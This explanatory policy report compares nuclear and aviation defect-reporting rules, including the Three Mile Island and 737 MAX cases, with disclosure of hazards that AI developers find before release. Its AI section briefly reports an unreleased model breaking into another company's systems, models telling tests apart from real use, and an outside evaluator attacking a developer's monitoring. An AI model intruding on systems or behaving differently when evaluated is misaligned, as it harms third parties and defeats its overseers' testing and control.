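# Manufacturer defect reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model for AI developers

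## Why manufacturers are made to report defects

In the United States, a company that sells safety parts to nuclear power plants, or that designs and builds aircraft, must tell the federal government when it learns of certain dangerous faults in its products, including some that have not yet hurt anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power, has required this since 1977 under 10 CFR Part 21. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and their manufacturers, has required it since 1970 under 14 CFR 21.3.

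The nuclear and aviation rules have easily confused numbers. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) sorts federal rules into titles by subject, and each title numbers its parts separately. Title 10, on energy, and Title 14, on aeronautics and space, both have a Part 21. Section 21.3 of Title 14 is the aviation rule itself, while section 21.3 of Title 10 only lists definitions for the nuclear rule, which is headed *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*. A reference to "Part 21" or "21.3" is therefore ambiguous without the title number.

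Both rules have recently drawn interest from people outside the two industries. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine industries, including nuclear power and aviation. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, called nuclear energy the most direct parallel to developing the most capable AI systems. The comparison is appealing because in each industry a private company may know things that other people's safety depends on.

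### Who knows first

An aircraft manufacturer has knowledge of its product that nobody else has. Its engineers chose the materials and ran the tests, and they can learn of problems from every airline that flies the model, while each airline sees only its own fleet. When the FAA first proposed the aviation rule in 1969, airlines already had to report certain problems, but the agency thought that manufacturers had the expertise "to evaluate the seriousness of the failure, defect, or malfunction". The FAA repeated that reasoning in the Federal Register's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposal to widen what manufacturers must disclose.

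In nuclear power, the company that knows most about a defect is often a supplier, a firm that sells safety-related parts, designs or services to a plant. A valve supplier knows how it made its valves and which other plants bought the same batch, but it may not know what each valve does once installed. Knowledge of a hazard can therefore be split between the supplier and the plant's owner, called the licensee because it holds the NRC's licence to build or operate the plant. The nuclear rule allows for this by requiring a supplier that cannot judge how serious a fault is to refer the matter to its customers within five working days.

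Manufacturers also have reasons not to report defects. A report can lead to an airworthiness directive, an FAA order that owners of an aircraft must correct an unsafe condition, and it alerts customers and competitors to the defect. Even a company with nothing to hide would rather have a solution before it reports a problem. Before the FAA issued the first version of the aviation rule in February 1970, some commenters wanted manufacturers to notify the agency only after they had solved a fault, or only after they had told their customers. The FAA refused because it wanted the earliest possible notice so that it could order a remedy itself.

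Some of the reluctance was reasonable. The FAA had proposed that manufacturers report within four hours, and many objected that this left no time to find out whether a fault was real. The agency agreed, extended the limit to 24 hours, and accepted that a manufacturer should first confirm the problem and assess its effects in a preliminary investigation. The FAA probably had little choice, since large numbers of unchecked reports would not have been useful. But the change also let manufacturers judge when they knew enough to report, so a company that would rather not confirm a defect can delay reporting it by prolonging the investigation.

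Penalties are not a simple fix for this. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant to help an industry learn from its failures from those meant to hold companies to account. They find that few do both, because fear of punishment discourages candour. For this reason, aviation has a separate voluntary reporting system, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. The nuclear and aviation defect rules, by contrast, require manufacturers to report to the regulator.

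### Three different duties

Discussions of "reporting" tend to mix up three obligations that arise at different moments. One is to file a defect report, a notice that a product could cause harm, whether or not anything has yet gone wrong. Suppose a supplier finds in its own test records that it has shipped several nuclear plants a batch of valves made from the wrong steel. No valve has failed, but the supplier must still notify the NRC if the wrong steel could cause a serious enough loss of safety.

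Under the nuclear rule, a part made from the wrong steel has a deviation, meaning it departs from the technical requirements in the purchase contract or an approved design. A deviation in a delivered part becomes a defect that the supplier must report only if it could create a substantial safety hazard, which is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of public health and safety. The aviation rule instead bases reporting on a list of dangerous occurrences, such as fires and engine failures.

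In an event report, by contrast, a licensee tells the regulator that something has already gone wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the licensee to notify the NRC within four hours if the plant's operating limits force it to begin shutting down the reactor, and within one hour if it declares an emergency. The NRC describes the vast majority of event reports as routine.

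The boundary between defect reports and event reports is less clear than these examples suggest. The same notification rule gives licensees eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The aviation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) covers both faults that have resulted in a listed occurrence and defects that could result in one. Wei and Heim describe the whole range as a sequence from hazards, to situations in which a hazard meets the outside world, to near misses, and finally to harm. A law that requires reports only later in this sequence leaves less time to prevent harm.

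A different duty to disclose arises when a company applies for approval. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must persuade the FAA that the design meets the agency's standards. The FAA then approves the design by issuing a type certificate, and the company that receives it is called the type certificate holder. The factory and each finished aircraft need further approvals. To get the type certificate, the applicant must analyse what would happen if the aircraft's systems failed, and must show that a failure that could destroy the aircraft would be expected to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

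The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this duty can fail. Boeing fitted larger engines in a new position and added flight control software called MCAS so that the aircraft would still handle as FAA standards require. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. It also extended MCAS, which had acted only at high altitude, to fairly low altitudes and speeds. Investigators generally found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed these changes to the FAA, which approved the aircraft in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after false data from a single sensor on each repeatedly activated MCAS.

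The arrangement was also weak because the FAA authorizes nearly every US manufacturer of large airliners, including Boeing, to make some findings of compliance on its behalf, so an applicant may submit its safety assessment to a unit inside its own company. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law requiring applicants to submit specified safety information, including how any system that can act without the pilots might fail, and to update it when they learn something new. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026) sets interim policy for applicants under that law, and the FAA (2025) has separately prohibited the knowing omission of material facts.

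Despite its failures here, disclosure to obtain approval has a strength that the other duties lack, because the regulator can withhold something the company wants. A supplier with bad test results on file is not seeking anything from the NRC, so the NRC cannot make it disclose them by withholding approval.

### An AI model before its release

A large AI model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the program and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests. The developer then has to find out what the model can do, because nobody specified its abilities in advance the way an engineer specifies the strength of a bolt.

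AI developers test their models for, among other things, dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or if the model escaped control. They might check whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computers. The results are often less definite than a finding that a batch of parts contains the wrong steel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that testing has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

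Meanwhile the company may already be using the model internally. Internal use means a developer's use of its own model for testing, research or any other task, and it can begin long before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company used widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development. Anthropic's staff reported that it made them on average four times as productive. Gains like that give a company little reason to leave a finished model unused while it prepares a release.

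Internal use is not necessarily safer than public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start the training of other models. A chatbot on a public website cannot do any of these things. Internal use can also affect people outside the company, as it did in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems.

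Once a developer releases a model to customers or the public, outsiders can learn about its faults. Users complain about it, academics probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Before release, Kwon and Casper argue, outsiders get none of these signals and learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear power, where NRC inspectors work on site. They also describe a circular problem. A regulator can demand records only if it knows that the law covers a company and its model, but until then it has no power to demand the facts that would establish this, such as how capable the model is and what the company uses it for.

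AI developers already disclose some weaknesses and risks. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also disclosed a leap in Mythos's hacking ability before it released the model. Both disclosures depended on Anthropic's consent. California and New York legally require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries do not let regulators check the underlying test results. Those two states and Illinois also require developers to report critical safety incidents, a category defined in law. Kwon and Casper object that incident reports capture a failure but miss the operations that led up to it.

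AI developers share other manufacturers' reasons for staying silent and have some of their own. Charnock and colleagues list several: details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, news of a large shift of that power towards internal use could spur rivals to speed up their own in-house research, and a description of safeguards could help someone evade them. Most of these are reasons not to publish the information, and they are much weaker if it goes only to a regulator that can keep it confidential, which is roughly what Charnock and colleagues propose. Confidentiality does not, however, address a company's worry that the regulator itself may dislike what it reads.

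A developer's testers might find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. If no customer has the model and no contract specifies what it should be unable to do, the finding is not a deviation under the nuclear rule. If nobody has used the ability, there is no event to report. If the company needs no one's permission to keep using the model in-house, the finding would not have to appear in any application. The company's staff would then know of a hazard that the government may know nothing about. The nuclear and aviation cases can help answer the question of when a company must tell the government about a hazard that only the company knows about.

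## The nuclear rule, step by step

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that created the NRC, puts the duty to report on individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations restates the section at the start of the nuclear rule. The duty applies to any director or "responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns or operates a nuclear facility or supplies its components. A responsible officer is a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work. These people must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain "information reasonably indicating" that a facility or component contains a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or that it violates the Atomic Energy Act or an NRC rule, order or licence in a way that relates to such a hazard. They are exempt only if they actually know that the NRC already has adequate information about the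 problem.

A company cannot meet that standard without a procedure, because the people who notice faults are rarely the people who must report them. An inspector at a pump factory, for example, is not a director and may not know whether a poor weld matters. The NRC proposed a regulation in March 1975 and issued it on 6 June 1977. Most of it concerns how a finding gets from the factory floor to an officer and then to the government. In 1992 the NRC's *Request for OMB Review*, a filing that justified the rule's paperwork to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, put the number of firms covered at about 12,000.

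### When a fault becomes a defect

The rule covers "basic components", which at most reactors are parts that affect one of three safety functions: containing the reactor's pressurized coolant, shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, or preventing and limiting accidents that could expose people off the site to serious doses of radiation. The definition also includes services such as safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting. A firm that sells only stress calculations for a pipe may therefore have to report an error in them to the NRC.

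Suppose the valves made from the wrong steel are for an emergency cooling system. The steel is a deviation because the purchase contract specified another grade. If the contract had not specified a grade, the steel would not be a deviation, however poor it was. The duty to evaluate faults therefore depends partly on how carefully the buyer wrote the contract.

The supplier's deadline begins with "discovery", which the NRC has defined since 1991 as the completion of the document that first records a deviation potentially associated with a substantial safety hazard. The deadline therefore does not begin when a technician notices the steel. Jones (1994), the agency's public contact for the 1991 amendments, later sent a valve manufacturer the official explanation, which is that some evaluation has to happen before anyone can say that a deviation exists. That is reasonable, but it sets no fixed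 limit on the time between noticing a problem and documenting it, so a firm that is slow to write things down gets more time than a diligent one. The only check is a general requirement that the firm's procedures identify defects "as soon as practicable".

The supplier then evaluates whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. The threshold, a "major reduction" in the protection of public health and safety, is vague, and the NRC explained it at public meetings in July 1977. One example was a moderate radiation exposure, which it put at more than 25 rem (a unit of dose) to a person's whole body, or 0.5 rem to someone in an area without access controls. The NRC also included a major degradation of essential safety equipment, and a major deficiency in design, construction, inspection, testing or use.

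The valves would probably come under equipment degradation. Nuclear plants duplicate their safety systems, but under the NRC's criteria a loss of redundancy is a major degradation if one further failure would leave the plant unable to perform a required safety function. A cracked valve in one cooling line can therefore qualify even while a second line works. The evaluator must also consider the fault together with the worst accident the plant is designed to withstand, and whether the same fault could disable the backup. If the wrong steel could crack in the heat of an accident, the hazard is substantial even if every valve works on the day of the evaluation.

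At that point the deviation is a defect. The regulation also recognizes some defects that involve no deviation. One is a condition involving a basic component that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in a plant's operating licence. Another is an "error, omission or other circumstance" in a certified or approved reactor design that could create a substantial safety hazard. These provisions matter because a part can match its contract exactly and still be dangerous. The evaluator still has a numerical limit or an approved design to guide the judgement.

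### The clocks

In this example of how the deadlines work, the supplier finishes documenting the wrong steel on Monday 2 March 2026 and takes all the time allowed at every stage.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier completes the document that records the deviation | Clock starts | Monday 2 March |
| Supplier finishes the evaluation, or sends the NRC an interim report | 60 days from discovery | Friday 1 May |
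| A director or responsible officer learns of the defect | 5 working days from the end of the evaluation | Friday 8 May |
| The NRC receives first notice, by fax or telephone | 2 days from when the officer learns | Sunday 10 May |
| The NRC receives the written report | 30 days from when the officer learns | Sunday 7 June |

The NRC might therefore first hear of the defect 69 days after the supplier documented it, and get the full report after 97 days. The two-day limit has no exception for weekends, and the NRC's operations centre answers the telephone 24 hours a day.

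Sixty-nine days is a long time under a statute that requires reporting "immediately". In its 1992 filing, the NRC explained that the duty to report arises once somebody has determined that the fault could create a substantial safety hazard, so on its reading everything before that is investigation. Until 1991 the rule put no limit on the investigation, and the notice that Jones sent out acknowledges a number of cases in which an "inordinate length of time" passed before the NRC was notified. The NRC had proposed a 30-day limit in 1988. More than half of the 35 commenters were concerned about the time limit, and industry warned that hurried evaluators would over-report. The NRC allowed 60 days instead and added the interim report for harder cases.

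An interim report describes the deviation and states when the supplier will finish evaluating it. The supplier does not have to telephone the NRC first. The regulation sets no limit on the completion date, so a difficult evaluation can run for months. But by the sixtieth day the supplier must either have reached a conclusion or have told the NRC that it has an unresolved problem, which removes much of the advantage of leaving an investigation unfinished.

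A supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation itself has five working days to tell its customers about it, and they must then evaluate it. Two commenters called five days too short. The NRC replied that the period begins only after the supplier has concluded that it cannot do the evaluation.

When a supplier hands the problem to its customers, a new evaluation also begins. If the valve supplier reached its conclusion on 1 May and told its customers on 8 May, a customer that held the valves as spares and documented the deviation the same day would have until 7 July to evaluate it. The customer's officer might learn of the defect on 14 July and the NRC on 16 July, 136 days after the supplier's original document. A supplier that waited two months to admit that it could not answer the question would struggle to show that it had acted as soon as practicable, but it would not have missed a fixed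 deadline.

A buyer that finds a deviation while inspecting a new delivery does not have to report it if it returns the part to the supplier for evaluation. If the buyer keeps the part, perhaps because no replacement is available, the NRC expects the buyer to do the evaluation.

A supplier that *can* evaluate a deviation and finds a defect must tell the NRC, but the rule does not require it to tell its customers. In 1991 the agency said it expected companies to keep one another informed but chose not to make this a requirement. In practice, a supplier has commercial and legal reasons to warn its customers, and the NRC circulates warnings about faults that may affect several plants. Still, the rule depends on the NRC to pass the information on promptly.

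### The report and the files behind it

The written report must identify the person reporting, the faulty component and the firm that supplied it. It must describe the defect and the hazard it creates, and give the date the company obtained the information. It must set out the corrective action, who is responsible for it and how long it will take, and any advice to customers. The rule requires these details only "to the extent known", so a company cannot postpone the report because it has not yet designed a repair.

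The most useful item may be the number and location of the components. The supplier has to list those in use, those it has supplied or may supply, and those it is still manufacturing. A report about a bad valve at one plant therefore also identifies the other plants with valves from the same batch. According to the 1992 filing, NRC staff read the reports mainly to find such shared problems, and the reports had led to numerous notices, letters and bulletins to the industry. The agency can later demand more information from the company. It can also withhold material from the public if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm and the agency judges that withholding it is in the public interest.

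The procedure costs little. In 1992 the NRC expected about 150 first notices, 150 written reports and 50 interim reports a year. It estimated that each written report would take a company 95 hours, or about $11,000 of professional time, and that its own staff would need 12 hours to review it. Two hundred written and interim reports is a small number for 12,000 organizations, and it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether defects were rare or companies were failing to report them. Licensees filed most of the reports in that period, although the rule was the NRC's main way of reaching suppliers that hold no licence.

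A company must also keep its evaluation of every deviation for at least five years, even if it decided there was nothing to report. Suppliers must keep their warnings to customers for five years and a list of their purchasers for ten. The NRC originally wanted the list kept for the life of each component, but suppliers pointed out that they could not know how long a component stayed in service. The NRC may inspect these records, as well as the company's premises and products.

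An inspector can therefore read why a company decided not to report a fault. Without that power, the evaluation would be entirely private, and a company could dismiss any fault as minor with little risk of being contradicted. But the power is only useful if inspectors use it. The 1992 filing budgeted 1,000 hours a year for reviewing evaluations, purchaser lists and similar records, which is about five minutes for each organization under the rule.

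To inform employees, every firm must post the regulation, section 206 and its own reporting procedures in a conspicuous place on its premises. If that is impractical, it can post section 206 with a notice naming the person who receives reports. People outside the rule's scope can also report a suspected defect directly to the NRC, which accepts collect calls and will keep their identity confidential as far as the law allows.

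### Exempt parts and personal penalties

Nuclear plants contain many ordinary industrial parts whose manufacturers may not know that a nuclear plant has bought them. Since 1978 the rule has exempted suppliers of such "commercial grade items". Before a plant can use an ordinary relay in a safety system, somebody has to "dedicate" it. This means identifying the characteristics its safety function depends on and verifying them by inspection, testing or analysis. Whoever does this, whether the plant, the manufacturer or a third party, takes on the duty to evaluate deviations and report defects.

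A part is not commercial grade, and does not qualify for the exemption, if a buyer could verify it only by inspecting it during manufacture. For parts that do qualify, the exemption moves responsibility to whoever has checked the part.

It also gives suppliers a way out of the rule. The NRC has described a petition complaining that many vendors would not maintain the evaluation and notification procedures for such a small market, which made safety-related parts harder to buy. Plants were turning to manufacturers without nuclear quality assurance programmes. The petitioner wanted lighter rules and so had a reason to overstate the problem, but the complaint is plausible. A reporting duty can drive away the companies that know most about the product if they have other customers.

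A supplier that remains under the nuclear rule must state in its own purchase contracts that the rule applies, where it does. For power reactors, this duty extends to every tier of suppliers of basic components.

A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC is personally liable to a civil penalty, in the amount set by the Atomic Energy Act. An officer may delegate the telephone call but remains responsible for the notification. The requirement to tell an officer within five working days makes it harder for executives to claim that they never heard about a defect. It helps less when engineers mistakenly decide, in good faith, that the wrong steel is harmless, because then nobody has to tell an officer and nobody has knowingly failed to report.

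The standard is stricter for licensees and for companies that seek or hold approval of a reactor design. They can face a civil penalty for failing to give notice or to follow the rule's other requirements, and the text does not require proof that anyone knew. The NRC can also act against a company that dedicates commercial parts and fails to identify or evaluate a deviation. For an ordinary supplier, the regulation specifies a civil penalty only for its officers, although the NRC did penalize the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Wilful violations of the rule's main duties can also be crimes.

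### How early the duty begins

In the basic case, the duty to report a deviation begins at delivery. If the valve supplier finds the wrong steel while the whole batch is still in its warehouse, and scraps the batch, it does not have to report the deviation. This makes sense for valves, since a valve in a warehouse cannot endanger a reactor. Several other provisions apply before delivery.

When a company is building part of a plant, a deviation can become a defect once the company has offered that part to the purchaser for acceptance, even if the purchaser has not yet accepted it. A 1991 clause lets operating plants meet most of their obligations through event reports, but parts that a plant has accepted and never installed remain under the nuclear rule.

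The duty to report starts even earlier for reactor designs. The NRC can certify a standard design, which companies may then use in later plants. An error in a certified design that could create a substantial safety hazard is a defect even if nobody has built the reactor. The rule also covers companies still applying for certification or approval, and their suppliers, and an applicant can be penalized for failing to report while its application is pending. For such designs, "basic component" includes information "approved or to be approved". It is less clear what an applicant must report before the NRC decides, because the definition of a defect refers to an error in a certification or approval and does not mention applications.

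The earliest duty applies during construction and predates the nuclear rule. In 1972 a regulation now numbered § 50.55(e) began requiring companies with permits to build nuclear power plants to report significant deficiencies in design and construction. The NRC wanted to learn of faults that could affect safety at any time in the plant's life, early enough to act on them. By 1991 it had been receiving about 750 such reports a year, compared with about 300 under the nuclear rule. These figures are only roughly comparable because the construction duty had different criteria and some faults were reported under both. The 1991 amendments gave the construction duty the same threshold and time limits as the nuclear rule.

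A newer regulation, § 53.605, repeats the construction duty for plants licensed under Part 53, a set of rules the NRC completed in 2026. It also covers companies licensed to make complete reactors in factories. The builder must report a defect in a final design that it has approved and released for construction, even if the repair would be simple.

Both construction rules also require companies to report a significant breakdown in quality assurance, the checks meant to catch faults, if it could have produced a defect. An NRC discussion draft on § 50.55(e) (2013) reproduces the wording, which makes the breakdown reportable "whether or not the breakdown actually resulted in a defect" in a design released for construction, installation or manufacture. A builder that discovers its inspectors have been signing forms without looking at the welds cannot wait until it finds a bad weld to report the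 problem. The NRC reasoned in 1991 that a quality assurance programme can be so deficient that it is itself a defect.

This part of the nuclear system comes closest to the situation of a company with an unfinished product. It applies even without a delivery, an accident or a known fault, but only to companies that already hold a permit or licence. The other early duties depend on a contract with a buyer or an application to the NRC. No provision requires a company to report a hazard in something it has designed for itself and not offered, sold or submitted to anyone. The nuclear industry has little need for such a provision, because a company cannot lawfully build and run a power reactor without the NRC's permission, whereas an AI developer needs no permission to use its own system internally.

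### Changes in 2026

The NRC amended the nuclear rule on 30 March 2026, when it published Part 53, an alternative way to license commercial reactors that does not assume they use ordinary water as a coolant. Part 53 took effect on 29 April, according to an NRC summary (2026). The amendments extend the nuclear rule to Part 53 plants, designs and suppliers. At these plants, a basic component is any safety-related structure, system or component. The definition omits the list of three functions because the list refers to features that some new reactors may not share. The time limits did not change, so the example that begins on 2 March works the same way under both versions.

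More changes are likely. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad package that would "clarify and update defect and noncompliance reporting requirements" (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The phrase resembles the title of the nuclear rule. The package would also update the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final version.

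NRC staff wanted to clarify the rule long before the executive order. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012) begins its list of problems with a lack of regulatory guidance. Clearer definitions might well produce better reports. But recordkeeping cuts that affected the evaluations companies must keep would make it harder for inspectors to question a decision not to report.

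The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would also amend the rule's definitions, as part of a new framework for very small reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists its final version for January 2027. Section 21.4 of the existing rule, under which only a written interpretation by the NRC's general counsel binds the agency, will expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

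The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal published in July 2026, could bring the change with the largest practical effect on suppliers, although it does not list the nuclear rule among the parts it would amend. It would offer applicants a streamlined set of quality assurance criteria as an alternative to the existing ones, and one of its aims is to remove, "when appropriate", NRC oversight of suppliers and vendors. Because the nuclear rule defines basic components for most reactors partly by the existing quality criteria, the NRC would have to reconcile the two texts. It would also have to decide how to check a supplier's evaluations if it no longer oversees the supplier.

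## Babcock & Wilcox and the warning before Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactor at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, which partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Thirteen months earlier, a company manager had written a memo explaining how operators could cause that kind of accident by shutting off emergency cooling too soon. The nuclear defect-reporting rule was in force by then, and the company had a written procedure for following it, but the warning did not reach the NRC until after the accident.

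Reactors of this type keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses coolant through it, which engineers call a small-break loss-of-coolant accident. The water level in the pressurizer can rise while this happens, because falling pressure lets steam form elsewhere in the system and push water towards the open valve. An operator who relies on that level will think the reactor has too much water when it has too little.

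On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level in the pressurizer rose, and operators shut off the high-pressure injection pumps that replace lost coolant. In a second incident, on 23 October, an operator bypassed the same pumps. The plant was at about a tenth of full power both times, and neither incident damaged the core.

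The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry, found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. The company did not tell its customers about these failures or stress them in its training. The nuclear rule may not have required it to report them, because the valve at Three Mile Island was not classified as safety-related.

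Several people inside the company saw the danger in what the operators had done. An NRC inspector reviewing the files in September 1979 listed their memos. J. J. Kelly wrote on 1 November 1977 about the guidance customers were getting on the injection pumps. Bert Dunn, manager of the emergency cooling analysis group, wrote more strongly on 9 February 1978 that if the Davis-Besse event had occurred at full power in a reactor with well-used fuel, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible fuel damage. A week later Dunn wrote again about when operators could safely stop the pumps. On 3 August another manager, D. F. Hallman, was still following up the question.

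Nobody resolved the warning before the accident. In the Kemeny Commission's phrase, it "fell between the cracks". Three Mile Island was close to full power when its relief valve stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. Operators misread the rising pressurizer level and cut back the injection pumps.

### The form that nobody filled in

*Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (Ward, 1980), an NRC investigation report, records how staff described the company's procedure for handling safety concerns. An employee who found a possible hazard filled in a Preliminary Report of Safety Concerns, and a manager signed it. The licensing section then sent copies to twelve units, and the relevant engineers evaluated the concern. If it proved reportable, the licensing section told the vice-president who served as the responsible officer.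 Before the accident, employees filed about 20 forms a year, and about one in five proved reportable.

Nobody had filed a form about Dunn's concern, although Dunn had sent the February memo to James Taylor, the manager of the licensing section. The procedure could work quickly once someone filed a form. On 7 April 1978 an employee filed one about a different small-break problem, which concerned an analysis. Five days later Taylor declared the problem reportable, and the company wrote to the NRC the same day. By 25 April the owners of seven reactors, including both at Three Mile Island, had announced new operating procedures and limits.

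The difference may have arisen because the April problem concerned the company's own calculations, while Dunn's concerned what operators might do in a customer's control room. Or staff may simply have judged an issue's importance by whether it arrived on a form. Henry Bailey, a licensing engineer, told Ward that a memo from late 1978 about another unresolved issue had made little impression. Bailey said the issue would have arrived on a form if it had been important. The engineers who wrote the memos, meanwhile, thought they should use the form only once they were sure of a hazard. One of them, Robert Jones, wanted documentation of the hazard before filing so as not to waste time.

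The staff's view after the accident is harder to excuse. In September 1979, six months after it, the NRC inspector heard that the staff responsible for Dunn's concern still did not consider it significant enough for the procedure.

In April 1978 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report that raised a concern close to Kelly and Dunn's. In it, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the utility, questioned how operators would respond to a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer, told the utility that it had already evaluated the concerns, and never passed them to other customers.

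Another group of memos, from late 1978, shows staff deciding what to tell the NRC. Toledo Edison, the owner of Davis-Besse, had asked to lower the water level in its steam generators from 10 feet to 3 during emergencies. While checking this request, engineers found that the formal analysis on file with the NRC assumed 32 feet, and that nobody had formally analysed a small break with the main coolant pumps running. They urged Babcock & Wilcox to do the missing analyses. One of them, Lucius Cartin, also suggested telling neither Toledo Edison nor the NRC. He told Ward that the agency might demand the analyses at unreasonably short notice and shut plants down over what the engineers thought was a technicality. Telling Toledo Edison would have amounted to telling the NRC, because licensees had stricter reporting duties.

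The engineers said that they had seen no safety hazard, and the company's first analysis with the pumps running, in January 1979, gives this some support because it found nothing unacceptable. But when the company extended the work after the accident, it found that stopping the pumps partway through a small break could itself be a problem. The NRC then required every plant of this general type to stop the pumps at the outset. The missing analysis therefore had some bearing on safety, which nobody could have known without doing it.

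The company failed at an early step of the process the rule required. Its engineers noticed the hazard, and Dunn's memo was already a rough evaluation of it, but the formal evaluation never began. There was therefore no conclusion to take to the vice-president, and no officer had anything to report to the NRC. In 1978 the rule set a deadline for notifying the NRC once an officer knew of a defect, but none for finishing the evaluation. Under the 1991 amendments, Dunn's memo might have started a 60-day period for evaluation, which would have ended on 10 April 1978, nearly a year before the accident. But a company that did not see poor operator guidance as a possible defect could have denied that the memo recorded a deviation at all.

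### Whether a report would have helped

The Kemeny Commission thought the warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident. In July 1979 John Ahearne, an NRC commissioner who had read about the memos in the newspapers, asked the agency's staff for their own view. Denton (1980), who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, replied in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. He believed that if the NRC had received information as explicit as Dunn's memo, it would have told licensees about the problem and required their procedures to caution against stopping the pumps early. A year would have been enough time for these steps to prevent much of the damage.

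Denton also said that a report from Babcock & Wilcox under the nuclear rule would have set off a high-priority review, while the same facts without the backing of the company or a utility would have received a much lower priority. The NRC already had Toledo Edison's November 1977 event report on a Davis-Besse incident, but it did not have the designer's opinion that the same sequence could wreck the core of a reactor running at full power. A defect report would have supplied that opinion.

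A report to the NRC might not have been enough to prevent the accident. Denton conceded that NRC staff had paid little attention to operating procedures before the accident, and the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC, like Babcock & Wilcox, had disregarded earlier warnings. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, was also poor at using information from elsewhere. Analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened its reports from other plants, which could take months to reach the training department, and the department held only one two-hour class a year on the subject. Metropolitan Edison had also misread a 1978 Babcock & Wilcox small-break analysis, perhaps the one behind the April report, and written the mistake into its emergency procedure. A report to the NRC would have improved the odds, probably by a lot, but the plant would still have had to train its operators.

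### A penalty for the lesser charges

The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), dated 10 April, charged Babcock & Wilcox with failing to put four safety matters through its procedure: the memos about the injection pumps, the missing 10-foot analysis, the missing analysis with pumps running, and the Michelson report. On the memos, the NRC held that the absence of sufficient operating instructions was itself a defect. This was a broad reading, since the charge could hold even if every pump and valve met its specification.

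The NRC counted 115 days of violation, from 4 December 1978 to the day of the accident. At $5,000 a day, the penalty would have been $575,000, but the Atomic Energy Act then capped penalties at $25,000 in any 30 days, so the NRC could propose only $100,000. The starting date is nearly ten months after Dunn's first memo, and it fits the two missing analyses better than it fits the warning about the pumps.

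The company took advantage of this. In *Babcock & Wilcox Reply to NRC Notice of Noncompliance*, Guilbert (1980), the vice-president in charge of the nuclear division, denied all four charges, called a formal contest time-consuming and expensive, and enclosed a cheque for the full amount "for Items 2 and 3 only", which concerned the missing analyses. On paper, Babcock & Wilcox therefore paid no penalty over the warning that might have prevented the accident. The NRC acknowledged the cheque in July and did not address the denial.

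The company changed its procedure to cover anything that "has or may have safety implications", whatever form the concern first took, and trained all its nuclear staff to use it. Guilbert still maintained that a company has to rely on the individual engineer to distinguish an undefined safety question from a substantial hazard. The NRC asked the company to go further by setting maximum times for evaluation and giving notice as soon as a hazard looked likely to be reportable, so that arguments about who would fund the work could not cause delay.

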